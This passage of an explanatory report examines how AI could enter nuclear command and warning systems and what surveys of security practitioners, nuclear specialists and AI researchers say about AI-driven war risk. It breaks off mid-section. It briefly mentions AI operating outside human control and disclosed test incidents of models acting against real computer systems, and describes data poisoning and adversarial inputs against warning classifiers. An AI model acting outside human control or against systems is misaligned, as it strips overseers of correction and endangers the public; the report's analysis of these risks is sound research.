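# How nuclear and security experts judge the risk that AI leads to war

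## How nuclear weapons are commanded and where AI could enter

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks that once required human intelligence, such as recognising an object in an image, forecasting an event or drafting a report. Armed forces use it to sift intelligence and suggest targets. The nuclear powers are also rebuilding the ageing networks their leaders would use to order a nuclear strike. Scholars of war, nuclear specialists, officials and AI researchers have asked whether AI could help cause a catastrophic war. They disagree about how such a war would start, partly because they are considering different kinds of AI.

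Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) means the people, sensors, communications and procedures a state uses to detect an attack, decide on nuclear use and send orders. Far more is public about the American network than about any other. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives an estimate of 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space, and says that sustaining and modernising the network may cost $154 billion between 2025 and 2034. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes an "always/never" rule that the network has to satisfy. The forces must always be able to carry out a president's order, whatever damage they have suffered, and no weapon may ever go off by accident or without that order. The two demands conflict because a measure that speeds a valid order can also speed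 a mistaken one.

Such a network can use very different types of software. Older military programs follow rules that people wrote, such as "if the heat exceeds this level, raise an alert". Machine-learning systems learn patterns from large amounts of data, so they can handle messier inputs but can also behave in ways their designers did not foresee. Language models such as ChatGPT and Claude are machine-learning systems that generate text. The United States already uses rule-based AI to combine early-warning data and is probably exploring machine learning, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), a report on a workshop of nuclear and AI specialists. It is unclear from public sources whether the network uses language models.

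### One alarm, from satellite to launch crew

Suppose an American satellite detects the heat of rockets rising from a Russian missile field. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021) estimates that missiles from Russian territory would take around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and that missiles from submarines near the coast might take half that. Every step after the detection has to fit into that time for the president to have the option of firing before the warheads land.

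**Detection.** Early warning means detecting a missile launch by satellite and radar and judging whether it is an attack. Infrared satellites register a launch within minutes of lift-off, and radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and Britain then track the missiles in mid-flight. Software does most of this work. According to *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025), the system automatically generates an alert when the data cross a preset threshold, such as a strong heat signature or a ballistic path, and American practice requires two independent kinds of sensor to agree. Two kinds are required because a glare of sunlight that confuses an infrared satellite should leave no trace on a radar.

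Machine learning could combine data from more sensors more quickly, separate warheads from decoys and perhaps reduce false alarms. But nobody has recorded a real nuclear missile attack, so developers would have to rely heavily on synthetic training data, a weakness that Saltini (2023) points out in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*. If one model processes both the satellite and the radar data, its errors may also affect both, removing the independence that the two-sensor rule relies on. For this reason, participants in crisis exercises that Saltini helped to run for the European Leadership Network, a research group, wanted a separate warning system.

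Officers at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that warns of attack on North America, assess the alert. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a partly censored 2011 instruction from Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for American nuclear forces. The instruction divides warning into detection, discrimination (deciding whether a launch is a threat) and notification. According to the instruction, the balance between catching every launch and issuing false reports can be adjusted, but the possibility of false reports "can never be eliminated". People therefore screen what the sensors send. In the 1980s figures that Hayes cites, officers convened many conferences to evaluate possible threats, and only six events went on to the next level, a threat assessment conference.

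Current software combines the raw sensor data, calculates trajectories and estimates where and when each warhead would land. A machine-learning model could compare those trajectories with intelligence about the adversary's forces, and a language model could write the summary that a commander reads. Either use would influence the judgment of the people who are supposed to catch the machine's mistakes.

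**The leaders' conference.** When a credible alarm reaches the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, senior commanders brief the president on the strike options and their consequences. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, estimates that the launch process takes two minutes for land-based missiles and twelve for submarine missiles. If an incoming missile's flight lasts 30 minutes, that leaves 18 to 28 minutes for detection, assessment, briefing and decision. The president has less than ten of those minutes, according to analysts cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), or two to three at best, according to a Nuclear Threat Initiative timeline.

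Command centres already have software that displays options and their likely consequences. Saltini and her co-authors expect AI to go further, recommending courses of action and re-ranking targets as new intelligence arrives. Experts disagree about whether this would give leaders more time. General Glen VanHerck, when he commanded NORAD, argued that AI could forecast threats earlier and so give leaders longer to decide. CSIS, the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, has taken up his argument. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop feared that fast analysis may instead encourage fast decisions and raise the tempo on both sides. They added that a government can also gain time by changing its doctrine. A study of presidential decision time by the Institute for Defense Analyses, which does research for the Pentagon, likewise lists several ways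 to gain time: better sensors, information requirements settled in advance, and better tools for presenting information to a president.

The president alone decides whether to launch nuclear weapons, and Lewis, a nuclear analyst, notes that nobody can countermand the order afterwards if the alarm proves false. The rules are stricter for the officers who handle the weapons, who always work in pairs or teams, as PBS has reported. After the president decides, pre-programmed systems compose an authenticated "emergency action message", which travels by landline, satellite, radio and relay aircraft to missile silos, bombers and submarines.

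AI could find surviving routes through a damaged network or help check that a message is genuine. Saltini considers a glitch in choosing communication paths far less serious than one in a system that informs the launch decision. Software could also, at least technically, conceivably replace the president or the launch crews, but that would be a much bigger change.

### Why the minutes are so few

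The time pressure comes as much from policy as from the speed of missiles. A state has a second-strike capability if it can retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. The United States gets much of this capability from submarines hidden at sea. Its silo-based missiles are at known locations, so an attacker could destroy many of them on the ground. To avoid losing them, a state with a launch-on-warning policy fires after its sensors report an attack but before the warheads arrive. American officials usually use the term "launch under attack". A 1968 history by the Air Force's Strategic Air Command, published by the National Security Archive (2019), describes firing on warning as the best military response to a submarine missile attack on the silos. The Carter and Reagan administrations later wrote such options into the war plan. A president may still choose to wait, and some analysts outside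 government want to drop prompt launch altogether because the time pressure makes errors more likely.

Strategic stability is a situation in which no nuclear state has a strong incentive to strike first or to race for more weapons. Secure second-strike forces support it, since a state that can still retaliate after being attacked does not need to fire immediately. Saltini describes how AI-assisted conventional weapons could undermine this stability by threatening a rival's nuclear forces and pushing that rival towards launch on warning. An alarm would then leave the rival's leaders with minutes to decide whether to launch, even if their own command network contained no AI.

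The American chain of command is only a partial guide to those of other countries, because the same software would carry different risks in each system. China has a simpler network with less Cold War equipment to replace, which makes it easier to install new technology. India and Pakistan place nuclear decisions under collective bodies led by their prime ministers. Both countries also concentrate command posts near their political centres, so a single failure could do more damage.

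### Deliberate, accidental and inadvertent use

Nuclear use is deliberate when a leader chooses it with a broadly correct understanding of events, as President Truman did at Hiroshima in 1945. It is accidental when it results from a fault. For example, sensors might register sunlight on clouds as incoming missiles, and a president might then retaliate for an attack that never happened. Cold War warning systems produced false alarms of roughly this kind.

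Inadvertent escalation occurs when a conflict grows in a way its participants did not intend. Suppose one side in a conventional war bombs a radar to protect its aircraft. The same radar also warns of nuclear attack, so the other side concludes that a nuclear strike is coming and fires first. Both governments acted deliberately and no equipment failed, but neither wanted the result. The example is realistic because most American NC3 systems serve both conventional and nuclear missions, an overlap that specialists call entanglement. This overlap extends to warning systems. Hayes shows that the same infrared satellites feed both the strategic warning system and regional centres that protect troops from short-range missiles, and that the regional centres knowingly accept more false reports to get warnings out faster.

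AI could affect all of these. A leader who believed that AI had located every enemy missile might strike deliberately, a faulty classifier could contribute to an accident, and rapid AI-assisted conventional operations could escalate beyond what either side intended.

### Four places where AI can enter

Public debate tends to focus on automated retaliation systems, often called "dead hands", which fire nuclear weapons or permit firing without a fresh decision by national leaders. A few American analysts have called for one. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, find very little interest in the idea in any government. Most of the major nuclear powers have made statements in favour of human control, but those statements barely address other uses of AI in nuclear command.

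When AI serves as an adviser, a person still makes the decision but relies on the AI's forecasts, options or recommendations. Erskine and Miller worry that leaders could end up merely endorsing outputs they can neither understand nor check. They also expect rival agencies to build their own systems, so a president in a crisis might receive conflicting assessments from several of them.

The risk of using AI to interpret sensor data depends heavily on the type of software. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop counted early warning among the low-stakes uses, while Saltini warns that one wrong output could present a natural phenomenon as a missile attack. These judgments are compatible because they concern different systems. The workshop participants were describing rule-based programs that merge data streams, with people checking the result, and they saw more risk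 when they discussed generative AI. Saltini has in mind deep-learning models whose reasoning nobody can yet inspect. Several public disagreements about "AI in early warning" also involve people discussing different kinds of software, and in her exercises Saltini found widespread confusion among policy experts about what the term AI covers.

AI in conventional forces lies outside NC3 but can still affect nuclear decisions. Better image analysis might reveal mobile missile launchers, and better ocean sensing might expose submarines. CSIS's *Surveillance, Situational Awareness, and Warning at the Conventional-Strategic Interface* describes surveillance, warning and targeting merging into one system that serves both conventional and nuclear purposes. A promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear launch does not address these effects.

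The evidence for current use is uneven across the four. Rule-based automation in warning and message handling is well documented. In 2025 General Anthony Cotton, as head of Strategic Command, called AI "central" to modernising NC3 but insisted that human judgment would remain final. American nuclear weapons laboratories have tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but on research tasks rather than in command posts. Much of the rest is inferred from official hints, as Saltini, Mishra and Reiner acknowledge of their own account.

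### The people making the judgments

Security scholars use history, theory, interviews, experiments and wargames to study why states go to war, how deterrence works and how crises escalate. Erskine, a political theorist, and Miller, an international security specialist, are typical in limiting their project to existing AI and in treating talk of machines escaping human control as a distraction from nearer dangers.

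Nuclear specialists know the weapons, the warning systems and the treaties. They study documents such as the 111-page instruction that Hayes read, and secrecy is their main handicap. Security practitioners are current and former officials, officers and analysts who work on defence, intelligence, diplomacy or weapons. They have seen from the inside how institutions behave, but may be unable to say what they know. Serving officers such as Cotton also speak for programmes they run.

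AI researchers build models or study how they learn, fail and resist correction. Some worry most about loss of control, meaning AI systems that act outside human direction in ways people cannot correct, and about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all fields. They may see war as a consequence of either, or of the race to build superintelligence first.

The groups overlap. Many nuclear specialists have served in government, and many security scholars write about nuclear weapons. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI, wrote a background paper for the Federation of American Scientists' workshop on how people interact with machines, which security scholars also study. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability* presented hypothetical scenarios to more than 60 officials,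 technical experts and campaigners in April 2025. Such meetings spread knowledge between the fields, but the scenarios were written for discussion and are not evidence that the events in them are likely.

An expert can therefore be well informed about one link between AI and war but guessing about another. It helps to ask which routes to war each group takes seriously, and on what grounds.

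## What surveys of security practitioners and AI experts found

The main surveys show which dangers each group takes seriously, but the questions differed from group to group. Researchers have asked American security practitioners about AI in general, including its military and nuclear uses, and nuclear specialists about nuclear war in general, with AI as a minor topic. AI researchers have mostly answered questions about misuse, loss of control and extinction. As a result, none of the headline figures measures the chance of a major war that would not have happened without AI.

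### Who answered the 2026 practitioner survey

The fullest evidence on practitioners comes from *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, funded by the Future of Life Institute. The survey team sent 350 invitations, and 111 people, all based in the United States, completed the questionnaire between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of these, 87% were serving or had served in government, for a median of ten years. They included retired generals, former under secretaries, senior diplomats, intelligence leaders and senior directors of the National Security Council, which advises the president.

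Each respondent faced more than 70 questions, most with fixed answer options, and the institute offered $150 for completing them. Most people answered online, and 16 answered in an interview. Everyone received the sections on general risks, warfare and policy. The sections on cybersecurity, nuclear weapons, and chemical and biological weapons were optional, and 42 people answered the nuclear one.

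The institute recruited through professional networks and asked participants to suggest others, so the percentages for these 111 people may not hold for American officials in general. The group leans heavily towards people who already work on AI. More than 93% had engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy, and 55% named technology or technology policy as a main field, against 35% for defence, command systems and weapons, though some named more than one field. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the sample probably over-represents people who consider AI an important policy issue. Every participant also saw the answer options in the same order, which can favour the options near the top.

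It also matters that the Future of Life Institute funded the survey, because it is a campaigning organisation. In October 2025 it published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The researchers take sole responsibility for their analysis, and there is no sign that the funder altered any answers. But the project was designed from the start to measure views on loss of control, and practitioners who find that subject far-fetched may have been less willing to spend up to 50 minutes on the questionnaire.

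### What practitioners think of AI in nuclear command

Half of those who answered the nuclear section were concerned about integrating current and near-term AI into NC3: 29% were "very concerned" and thought the risks clearly outweighed the benefits, and 21% were somewhat concerned. Another 21% viewed integration positively, and the remaining 29% were neutral or had mixed views.

With 42 respondents, 50% is 21 people and 21% is nine, so one person changing an answer would move a result by more than two percentage points. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 15 points either way around a figure of 50%, and this sample was not random. The group was also less specialised than the heading "nuclear weapons" implies. Only 15% of all the survey's respondents, about 17 people, listed chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons among their fields, so at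 least 25 of the 42 had their main expertise elsewhere, mostly in defence. The result is good evidence that more people in this circle are worried than enthusiastic, but it does not reliably show the exact balance among people who have run nuclear forces.

The respondents then ranked the AI-related risks to nuclear weapons systems. Erroneous or ambiguous AI output and automation bias under time pressure tied for first, with 62% of respondents placing each in their top three. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgment or other evidence should prevail. Limited transparency, the difficulty of seeing how a system reached its answer, came next at 52%.

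Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe the first of these risks as faulty strategic warning in their summary of the nuclear results, but as faulty recommendations in the detailed finding. These failures occur at different points in the chain of command, since a system can wrongly report an attack or give bad advice about a real one. Respondents' written answers cover both. Several feared a false warning or spoofed data, and others feared that leaders would place too much confidence in an AI prediction of how an adversary would respond. Both groups feared unplanned nuclear use more than a deliberate attack.

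Like the participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop, many respondents also distinguished between types of software. They thought that predictable, traceable programs might be trustworthy, but several said that generative models could not be, because an operator in a crisis would have no time to check their output. Respondents were willing to trust current AI with some protective functions in a nuclear crisis, but trusted it far less with command authority. Almost none of them thought the American government was prepared to manage AI in nuclear systems.

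Among respondents, 76% expected AI to affect deterrence or strategic stability, and 12% expected no significant change. At least moderate concern that competition over AI in NC3 would intensify an arms race was shared by 72%. Respondents disagreed about the direction of the effect on deterrence. Some thought AI could reduce reliance on nuclear weapons, others thought it could strengthen deterrence, and some doubted that any good outcome was realistic. Several worried less about the superpowers than about weaker states. They feared that such a state might build an automated retaliation system to compensate for its vulnerability, and that the system might malfunction.

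Among the same respondents, 72% supported confidence-building measures specific to AI, such as agreed exchanges of information, and 62% wanted prohibitions on particular uses. Using AI to help verify treaties had 59% support, and in their written answers respondents described better verification and monitoring as the clearest benefit AI could bring in the nuclear field. Only 26% wanted to rely on informal norms alone.

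### Red lines, China and the future of war

The whole sample received the questions on warfare, so more people answered them. Agreement was strongest on nuclear launch. When asked which uses of AI should be off limits, 96% said that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 89% said that AI should not autonomously control nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

Support fell as the proposed limits came closer to what armed forces might do. Seventy percent would bar AI from starting military actions that could cause escalation between states, 67% would bar autonomous cyber operations, and 56% would bar lethal action without human authorisation. The near-unanimous support for barring AI from launch decisions is therefore the least surprising result, since hardly any government wants machines to make them. The US Senate Armed Services Committee drew a similar line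 in July 2026, when it approved a bar on AI deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon but left out a proposed ban on AI in nuclear targeting.

Respondents' top concern about military AI was that it would push operational decisions beyond the pace of human command, which 62% put among their three greatest worries. Technical failures that set off unintended escalation ranked lower. No respondent included "no concerns" in their top three.

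On relations between the United States and China, 54% of respondents expected AI to increase the risk of escalation, 7% expected it to reduce the risk, and 27% were uncertain. The remaining 12% chose "other", usually because they thought the effect would depend on how each country used AI and which had the advantage. The question asked only about the direction of the change, so the 54% could include both people who expected a slight rise in a small risk and people who expected war.

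Answers to a separate question, on how AI would reshape conflict, were much less alarming. The largest group, 32%, was unsure, while 23% chose new great-power conflict, 19% chose more frequent regional conflicts, and 15% expected no significant change. Many practitioners thus seem to believe AI will make a US–China crisis more dangerous without expecting great-power war to be AI's main effect.

When asked for the three greatest threats from AI to American security, 72% of respondents included misuse by adversaries, for example to make biological or cyber weapons, and 51% included automated disinformation. Weaknesses in the security of AI systems and the gradual surrender of human control to machines tied at 39%.

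Respondents favoured diplomacy but had limited faith in it. About 61% thought the United States should pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, and 10% were opposed. But when rating ways to prevent an AI catastrophe, they put international coordination last, well below model testing and technical safeguards.

### Loss of control and mass death

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked these practitioners when AI systems with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains would appear, and the median answer was 2032. The median was 2038 for systems that significantly surpass humans in all domains, although twenty respondents said such systems would never appear. A few people rejected the categories, arguing that AI companies define them to attract investment.

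Respondents' median estimate of the probability that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33%. Answers varied widely, with the middle half running from 15% to 75% and clusters towards both ends, but 87% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. The survey closed on 15 July 2026, before OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute disclosed incidents in which models under test had acted against real computer systems, so alarm at those disclosures cannot explain the result.

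"Outside human control" does not specify any level of harm, and respondents gave much lower probabilities for mass death. For an AI-caused catastrophe killing more than ten million people before 2050, 26% of respondents put the probability at 10% or higher. Most gave lower figures, typically between 1% and 5%. A majority put the chance of AI causing human extinction within the next 50 years below 1%. These answers imply that most respondents think AI could escape human control without causing mass death.

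The survey report also emphasises that 61% of respondents placed the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they considered acceptable. This percentage covers only the 56 of 111 respondents who gave a usable answer to both questions, so it represents about 34 people, or under a third of the sample. About nine of the 34 chose the same range for both answers, so their estimates might be slightly above or below their own limits. The other 25 or so gave estimates clearly higher than they would accept. Of those asked to name a limit, 24% said they were too uncertain to do so.

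None of these questions separates war from other risks, so a respondent who feared an engineered pandemic could have given the same answers about catastrophe as one who feared a nuclear exchange.

### How nuclear specialists forecast nuclear war

The threshold of ten million deaths also appears in an earlier study of nuclear risk, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, which shares an author, Bridget Williams, with the practitioner survey. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) defined a nuclear catastrophe as one or more incidents in which nuclear weapons kill more than ten million people within five years. They asked for the probability of one by 2045, a century after Hiroshima.

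The two main groups of participants were 110 experts and 41 superforecasters, people selected for their unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments. Each expert had worked on matters relevant to nuclear weapons policy for at least five years, or two if they also held a relevant graduate degree. From March to May 2024, the researchers ran a survey on the causes of nuclear war, and from June to August they ran another on policies. Participants spent a median of nine hours on the two surveys and explained their reasoning in writing, so their answers were more considered than most survey responses.

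The median expert put the probability of a nuclear catastrophe at 5%, and the median superforecaster at 1%. Experts disagreed widely, with the middle half of their forecasts running from 1% to 18.5%, compared with 0.15% to 2.3% for superforecasters. A separate sample of 401 members of the public gave a median of 10%.

Participants who gave high forecasts pointed to tension between nuclear powers, the spread of nuclear weapons, new military technologies and the decline of arms control. Those who gave low ones stressed that no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, that leaders want to avoid catastrophe, and that ten million deaths would probably require attacks on several major cities. Participants thought a catastrophe would most likely begin between Russia and NATO, but they spread the risk fairly evenly across that confrontation and those between China and the United States,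 on the Korean Peninsula, between India and Pakistan, and between Israel and Iran.

To find out what drove the forecasts, Williams and colleagues asked participants how likely certain events were before 2030 and how each event, if it occurred, would change their forecast of catastrophe. The table gives the median answers. "Fighting" means more than 500 deaths in militarised conflict in one calendar year.

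| Event before 2030 | Experts: chance of event | Experts: risk of catastrophe multiplied by | Superforecasters: chance of event | Superforecasters: risk of catastrophe multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China invades Taiwan | 25% | 2.3 | 19% | 1.9 |
| Iran acquires nuclear weapons | 25% | 1.5 | 30% | 1.2 |
| Fighting between India and Pakistan | 20% | 1.4 | 6.5% | 1 (no change) |
| Fighting between Russia and a NATO member other than the United States | 10% | 3 | 5.5% | 1.9 |
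| Fighting between Russia and the United States | 5% | 3.1 | 1.8% | 2.8 |
| A deliberate nuclear attack | 1% | 4 | 0.5% | 6.7 |
| A nuclear launch in the mistaken belief of being under attack | 1.3% | 3 | 0.1% | 3 |
| A weapon explodes without orders from leaders | 1% | 1 (no change) | 0.05% | 1 (no change) |

The multipliers show how participants would react to news of an event, not what the event itself would cause. If China invaded Taiwan, for instance, participants would also learn something about the intentions of China's leaders.

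The row on mistaken launches bears most directly on AI. Williams and colleagues call these launches "inadvertent" and reserve "accidental" for a weapon that explodes without any order. The median expert considered a mistaken launch slightly more likely than a deliberate attack, while the median superforecaster considered it one-fifth as likely. Nuclear specialists therefore worry about false alarms even when AI isn't mentioned. But both groups thought a conventional war involving a nuclear power was far more likely than a mistaken launch or a deliberate attack.

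### AI's small place in the nuclear forecasts

Williams and colleagues asked about AI mainly as something governments might restrict, and did not ask anyone to estimate the chance that it would cause a nuclear war. They asked how likely it was that every state with declared nuclear weapons would promise to keep humans in control of launch. They also asked about a policy under which the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France would jointly develop a way to assess the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) and agree to a moratorium on high-risk AI models there.

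The median expert thought the AI policy would cut the risk of nuclear catastrophe by 20%, and the median superforecaster thought 7%. The median expert expected the same 20% reduction from "failsafe reviews", in which every nuclear-armed state would look for ways its own systems might cause a mistaken launch, and a larger reduction, 25%, only from a secure communications network linking the leaders of nuclear states. No participant included in the analysis thought the AI policy would increase the risk, while 22% of experts and 14% of superforecasters thought it would make no difference.

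This is the closest any of these studies comes to estimating AI's share of nuclear danger. If restricting AI in NC3 would remove a fifth of the risk, the median expert must see AI as a substantial contributor by 2045. But the policy combines two measures, and some of the benefit could come from five rival governments cooperating on any shared nuclear problem. To limit one source of confusion, the researchers asked participants to consider only what an agreement would cause, not what it would reveal about relations between the states. The experts gave the policy a 20% chance of adoption, the highest for any of the six general policies they assessed, and the superforecasters gave it 9%.

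AI-assisted sensing might make ballistic missile submarines easier to find. The median participant reported no change in their forecasts when asked to suppose that these submarines had become more detectable. Many participants did change their forecasts, but some raised them and others lowered them.

The sample has gaps that matter for all these results. Most participants worked at universities and think tanks, and most lived in the United States or Western Europe. South Asia was well represented, but very few participants came from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. The survey was available only in English. Experts with government affiliations tended to give lower forecasts than those working in advocacy, but the numbers were too small to establish a real difference.

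### Carnegie's test of escalation forecasts

*Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), a pilot study from the Carnegie Endowment, shows how much disagreement a median can hide. In 2024, 36 nuclear specialists, country experts and skilled forecasters took part in three one-day workshops on crises between the United States and North Korea, Russia or China. Every workshop used four imaginary crises set in 2029, each of which began with 25 deaths.

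The participants estimated the chance that each crisis would pass from one stage to the next. The five stages were, in order, 100 further deaths, a nuclear alert, nuclear use by the adversary in its region, American nuclear use, and a nuclear attack on an American state. Because the estimates are multiplied together, small differences at each stage produce very large differences in the overall probability. Someone who gives each stage a 10% chance arrives at 1 in 100,000 for the whole sequence, while someone who gives each stage a 1% chance arrives at 1 in 10 billion.

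The actual disagreements were larger still. For one of the crises with China, the highest estimate of the probability of all-out nuclear war was about 100 billion billion times the lowest (twenty orders of magnitude). Differences between the smallest figures probably mean little, since they all amount to "practically impossible". But the estimates varied too much for the researchers to say whether a crisis with North Korea was more dangerous than one with Russia or China.

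The Carnegie Endowment found no relationship between participants' areas of expertise and their estimates of escalation. The exercise did not set out to measure the effect of AI. But specialists' estimates of the risk of nuclear escalation differ by far more than a factor of two, so anyone who claims that AI doubles this risk is doubling a disputed figure.

### What AI experts have said about war

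AI experts have answered fewer questions about war. The most recent large study, MIT's *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), surveyed 272 international experts using the Delphi method, in which a panel answers questions in several rounds and sees a summary of the group's answers before responding again. According to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, the panel named national security and information as two of the three sectors most vulnerable to AI risk over the next five years. This judgment about where harm will fall could reflect fear of espionage, cyberattacks or propaganda just as easily as fear of war.

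Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. They collected the answers in late 2023, so the results are older than the publication date suggests. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would lead to human extinction or to a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

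The researchers also rated how much concern various scenarios deserved. None of the scenarios was a war between states. The closest were dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, and a powerful AI system with badly chosen goals causing a catastrophe, for instance by developing and using weapons. The scenarios that more than half of respondents thought deserved substantial or extreme concern included the spread of false information, authoritarian control of populations and worsening inequality.

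In 2022, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, by Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, surveyed people who work on natural language processing, the field that gave rise to language models. Of the respondents, 36% agreed it was plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. This result is often quoted as if it were about nuclear war, but the question mentioned nuclear war only to indicate the scale of the catastrophe, and respondents could agree while thinking of something quite different. They could also consider such a catastrophe plausible without thinking it likely. The survey predates the release of ChatGPT, so its results are now mainly of historical interest.

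### Why the figures cannot be subtracted

The table shows why these numbers cannot be used to calculate how much more one group worries than another.

| Study | Who answered | Outcome | Time span | Cause | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | US security practitioners | AI operates outside human control, with no level of harm stated | Ten years | AI | Median probability 33% |
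| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | US security practitioners | More than ten million deaths | Before 2050 | AI, by any route | 26% of people gave a probability of 10% or more |
| Williams and colleagues | Nuclear experts; superforecasters | More than ten million deaths within five years | By 2045 | Nuclear weapons, for any reason | Median probabilities 5% and 1% |
| Grace and colleagues | Published AI researchers | Extinction or permanent, severe loss of human power | No deadline | AI | Median probability 5% |
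| Michael and colleagues | Language-processing researchers | Catastrophe at least as bad as all-out nuclear war | This century | Decisions made by AI | 36% of people called it plausible |

The median estimates from nuclear specialists and AI researchers are both 5%, but they measure different risks, so they don't show that the two groups consider nuclear war and AI equally dangerous. The nuclear figure covers about two decades and an event that most of humanity would probably survive, while the AI figure has no deadline and includes human extinction.

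Subtracting the nuclear forecast from the practitioners' estimates of AI catastrophe would not give the risk from AI alone, because the two overlap. A nuclear war caused by AI would count in both. A nuclear war over Taiwan in which AI played no part would count only in the nuclear forecast, and an AI-designed pandemic would count only in the AI estimates. None of the studies measures the overlap, which is the risk that AI leads to nuclear war.

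Even within one field, estimates can vary greatly depending on how the event is defined. Williams and colleagues list earlier nuclear forecasts and convert them into annual rates. In a 2005 survey organised by the American senator Richard Lugar, the median expert saw a 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years, or about 2.2% a year. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, twelve specialists gave a median of 3.4% for nuclear weapons killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, or about 0.12% a year. The 5% forecast for 2045 converts to roughly 0.24% a year. The highest of these rates is about eighteen times the lowest, and much of that gap probably reflects the difference between one nuclear attack and the deaths of hundreds of millions of people.

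### Common ground

Respondents to the practitioner survey expected human-level AI in the early 2030s, close to the dates that professional forecasters give, and most thought there was a real chance of losing control of AI within a decade. These answers partly reflect who took part, since people who work on AI policy are more likely to have met these ideas and taken them seriously. The survey still shows that many experienced officials hold such views, contrary to the common picture in which AI researchers worry about losing control of AI and security officials dismiss the idea as science fiction.

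Practitioners put misuse and disinformation at the top of their list of threats, and AI researchers also rated false information among the most worrying scenarios. Neither group treated a war started by a machine as the typical way AI would do harm.

Agreement is strongest on restricting AI in nuclear command. Practitioners overwhelmingly wanted humans to make launch decisions, and most of those who answered the nuclear questions favoured banning some uses of AI. In the 2024 study, 78% of nuclear experts and 86% of superforecasters thought that an assessment framework combined with a moratorium on high-risk models would reduce the chance of catastrophe. People can support such limits for different reasons, and even specialists who think a mistaken launch is very unlikely may not want software to make one easier.

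Disagreement within each group is often wider than the differences between groups, so knowing that someone is a nuclear specialist or a former official doesn't help much in predicting how much danger they see. The middle half of practitioners' estimates ranged from 15% to 75% for loss of control. For nuclear catastrophe, the middle half of nuclear experts' estimates ranged from 1% to 18.5%, which is far wider than the gap between the median expert and the median superforecaster.

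## The view that AI makes accidental nuclear war more likely

The nuclear specialists who worry most about error assume that AI will work more or less as designed, inside a command network that leaves a president a few minutes to decide. They consider even this dangerous, because much simpler equipment has already reported nuclear attacks that never took place.

On this view, AI could produce a false or ambiguous warning, give leaders advice they have no time to check, or run conventional forces faster than commanders can restrain them. The evidence on false warnings is by far the best, because those from the Cold War are documented in detail.

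### How a false warning becomes a crisis

Many false warnings start with a sensor that has detected something real. At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon's command centre telephoned Colonel William Odom, an aide to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, to say that a warning system had reported a missile launch from a submarine off Oregon. Odom called the experience "chilling" and wondered how to use the four or five minutes left, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). Hart and Goldwater (1980), who investigated the system for the Senate, reported in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that it had detected an old rocket body about to fall out of orbit.

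A machine-learning model in the same position would compare the radar track with examples from its training and score how closely the track resembled a missile. Above a certain score, the display would report a launch, and duty officers would look for a second source. Meanwhile, forces would begin to protect themselves. In a 1980 memorandum, US Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter that the bombers' alert status had to rise on any missile warning, however unlikely the warning looked in retrospect. An adversary might notice the bombers starting their engines and raise its own readiness. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), journalists asked the Pentagon in 1980 whether this could set off a chain reaction. An official would not rule it out, and said he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

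Such a model would have much better training data on missiles than on attacks. Decades of test launches have produced data on what a rocket looks like to satellites and radars. Austin Long, a nuclear scholar at MIT who used to work on strategic stability for the US Joint Staff, counts this data as an advantage in a background paper for the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). But developers would have to invent the examples of attacks, including raids that began with strikes on the satellites and radars, so the model would learn what they expect a war to look like. Aguirre, in his paper for the Federation of American Scientists' 2025 workshop, warned about language models that write imaginary nuclear crises and then train on them.

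An enemy could also feed the system false inputs. Changes to an image that a person wouldn't notice can make a classifier mislabel it, and an attacker with access to the training data can plant errors there, which is called data poisoning. A nuclear state would gain little by convincing its rival that an attack was under way, so it would more likely use these methods to hide a real launch or discredit the warning system. A third party might have other motives. Either attacker would have to break into closed military networks or imitate a rocket's heat in front of a satellite, which is much harder than altering an image.

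### How much an alarm should count

Whether officers should believe an alarm depends on how reliable the detector is and how likely an attack was before the alarm sounded. Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability in light of new evidence, combines the two. The numbers in this illustration are invented.

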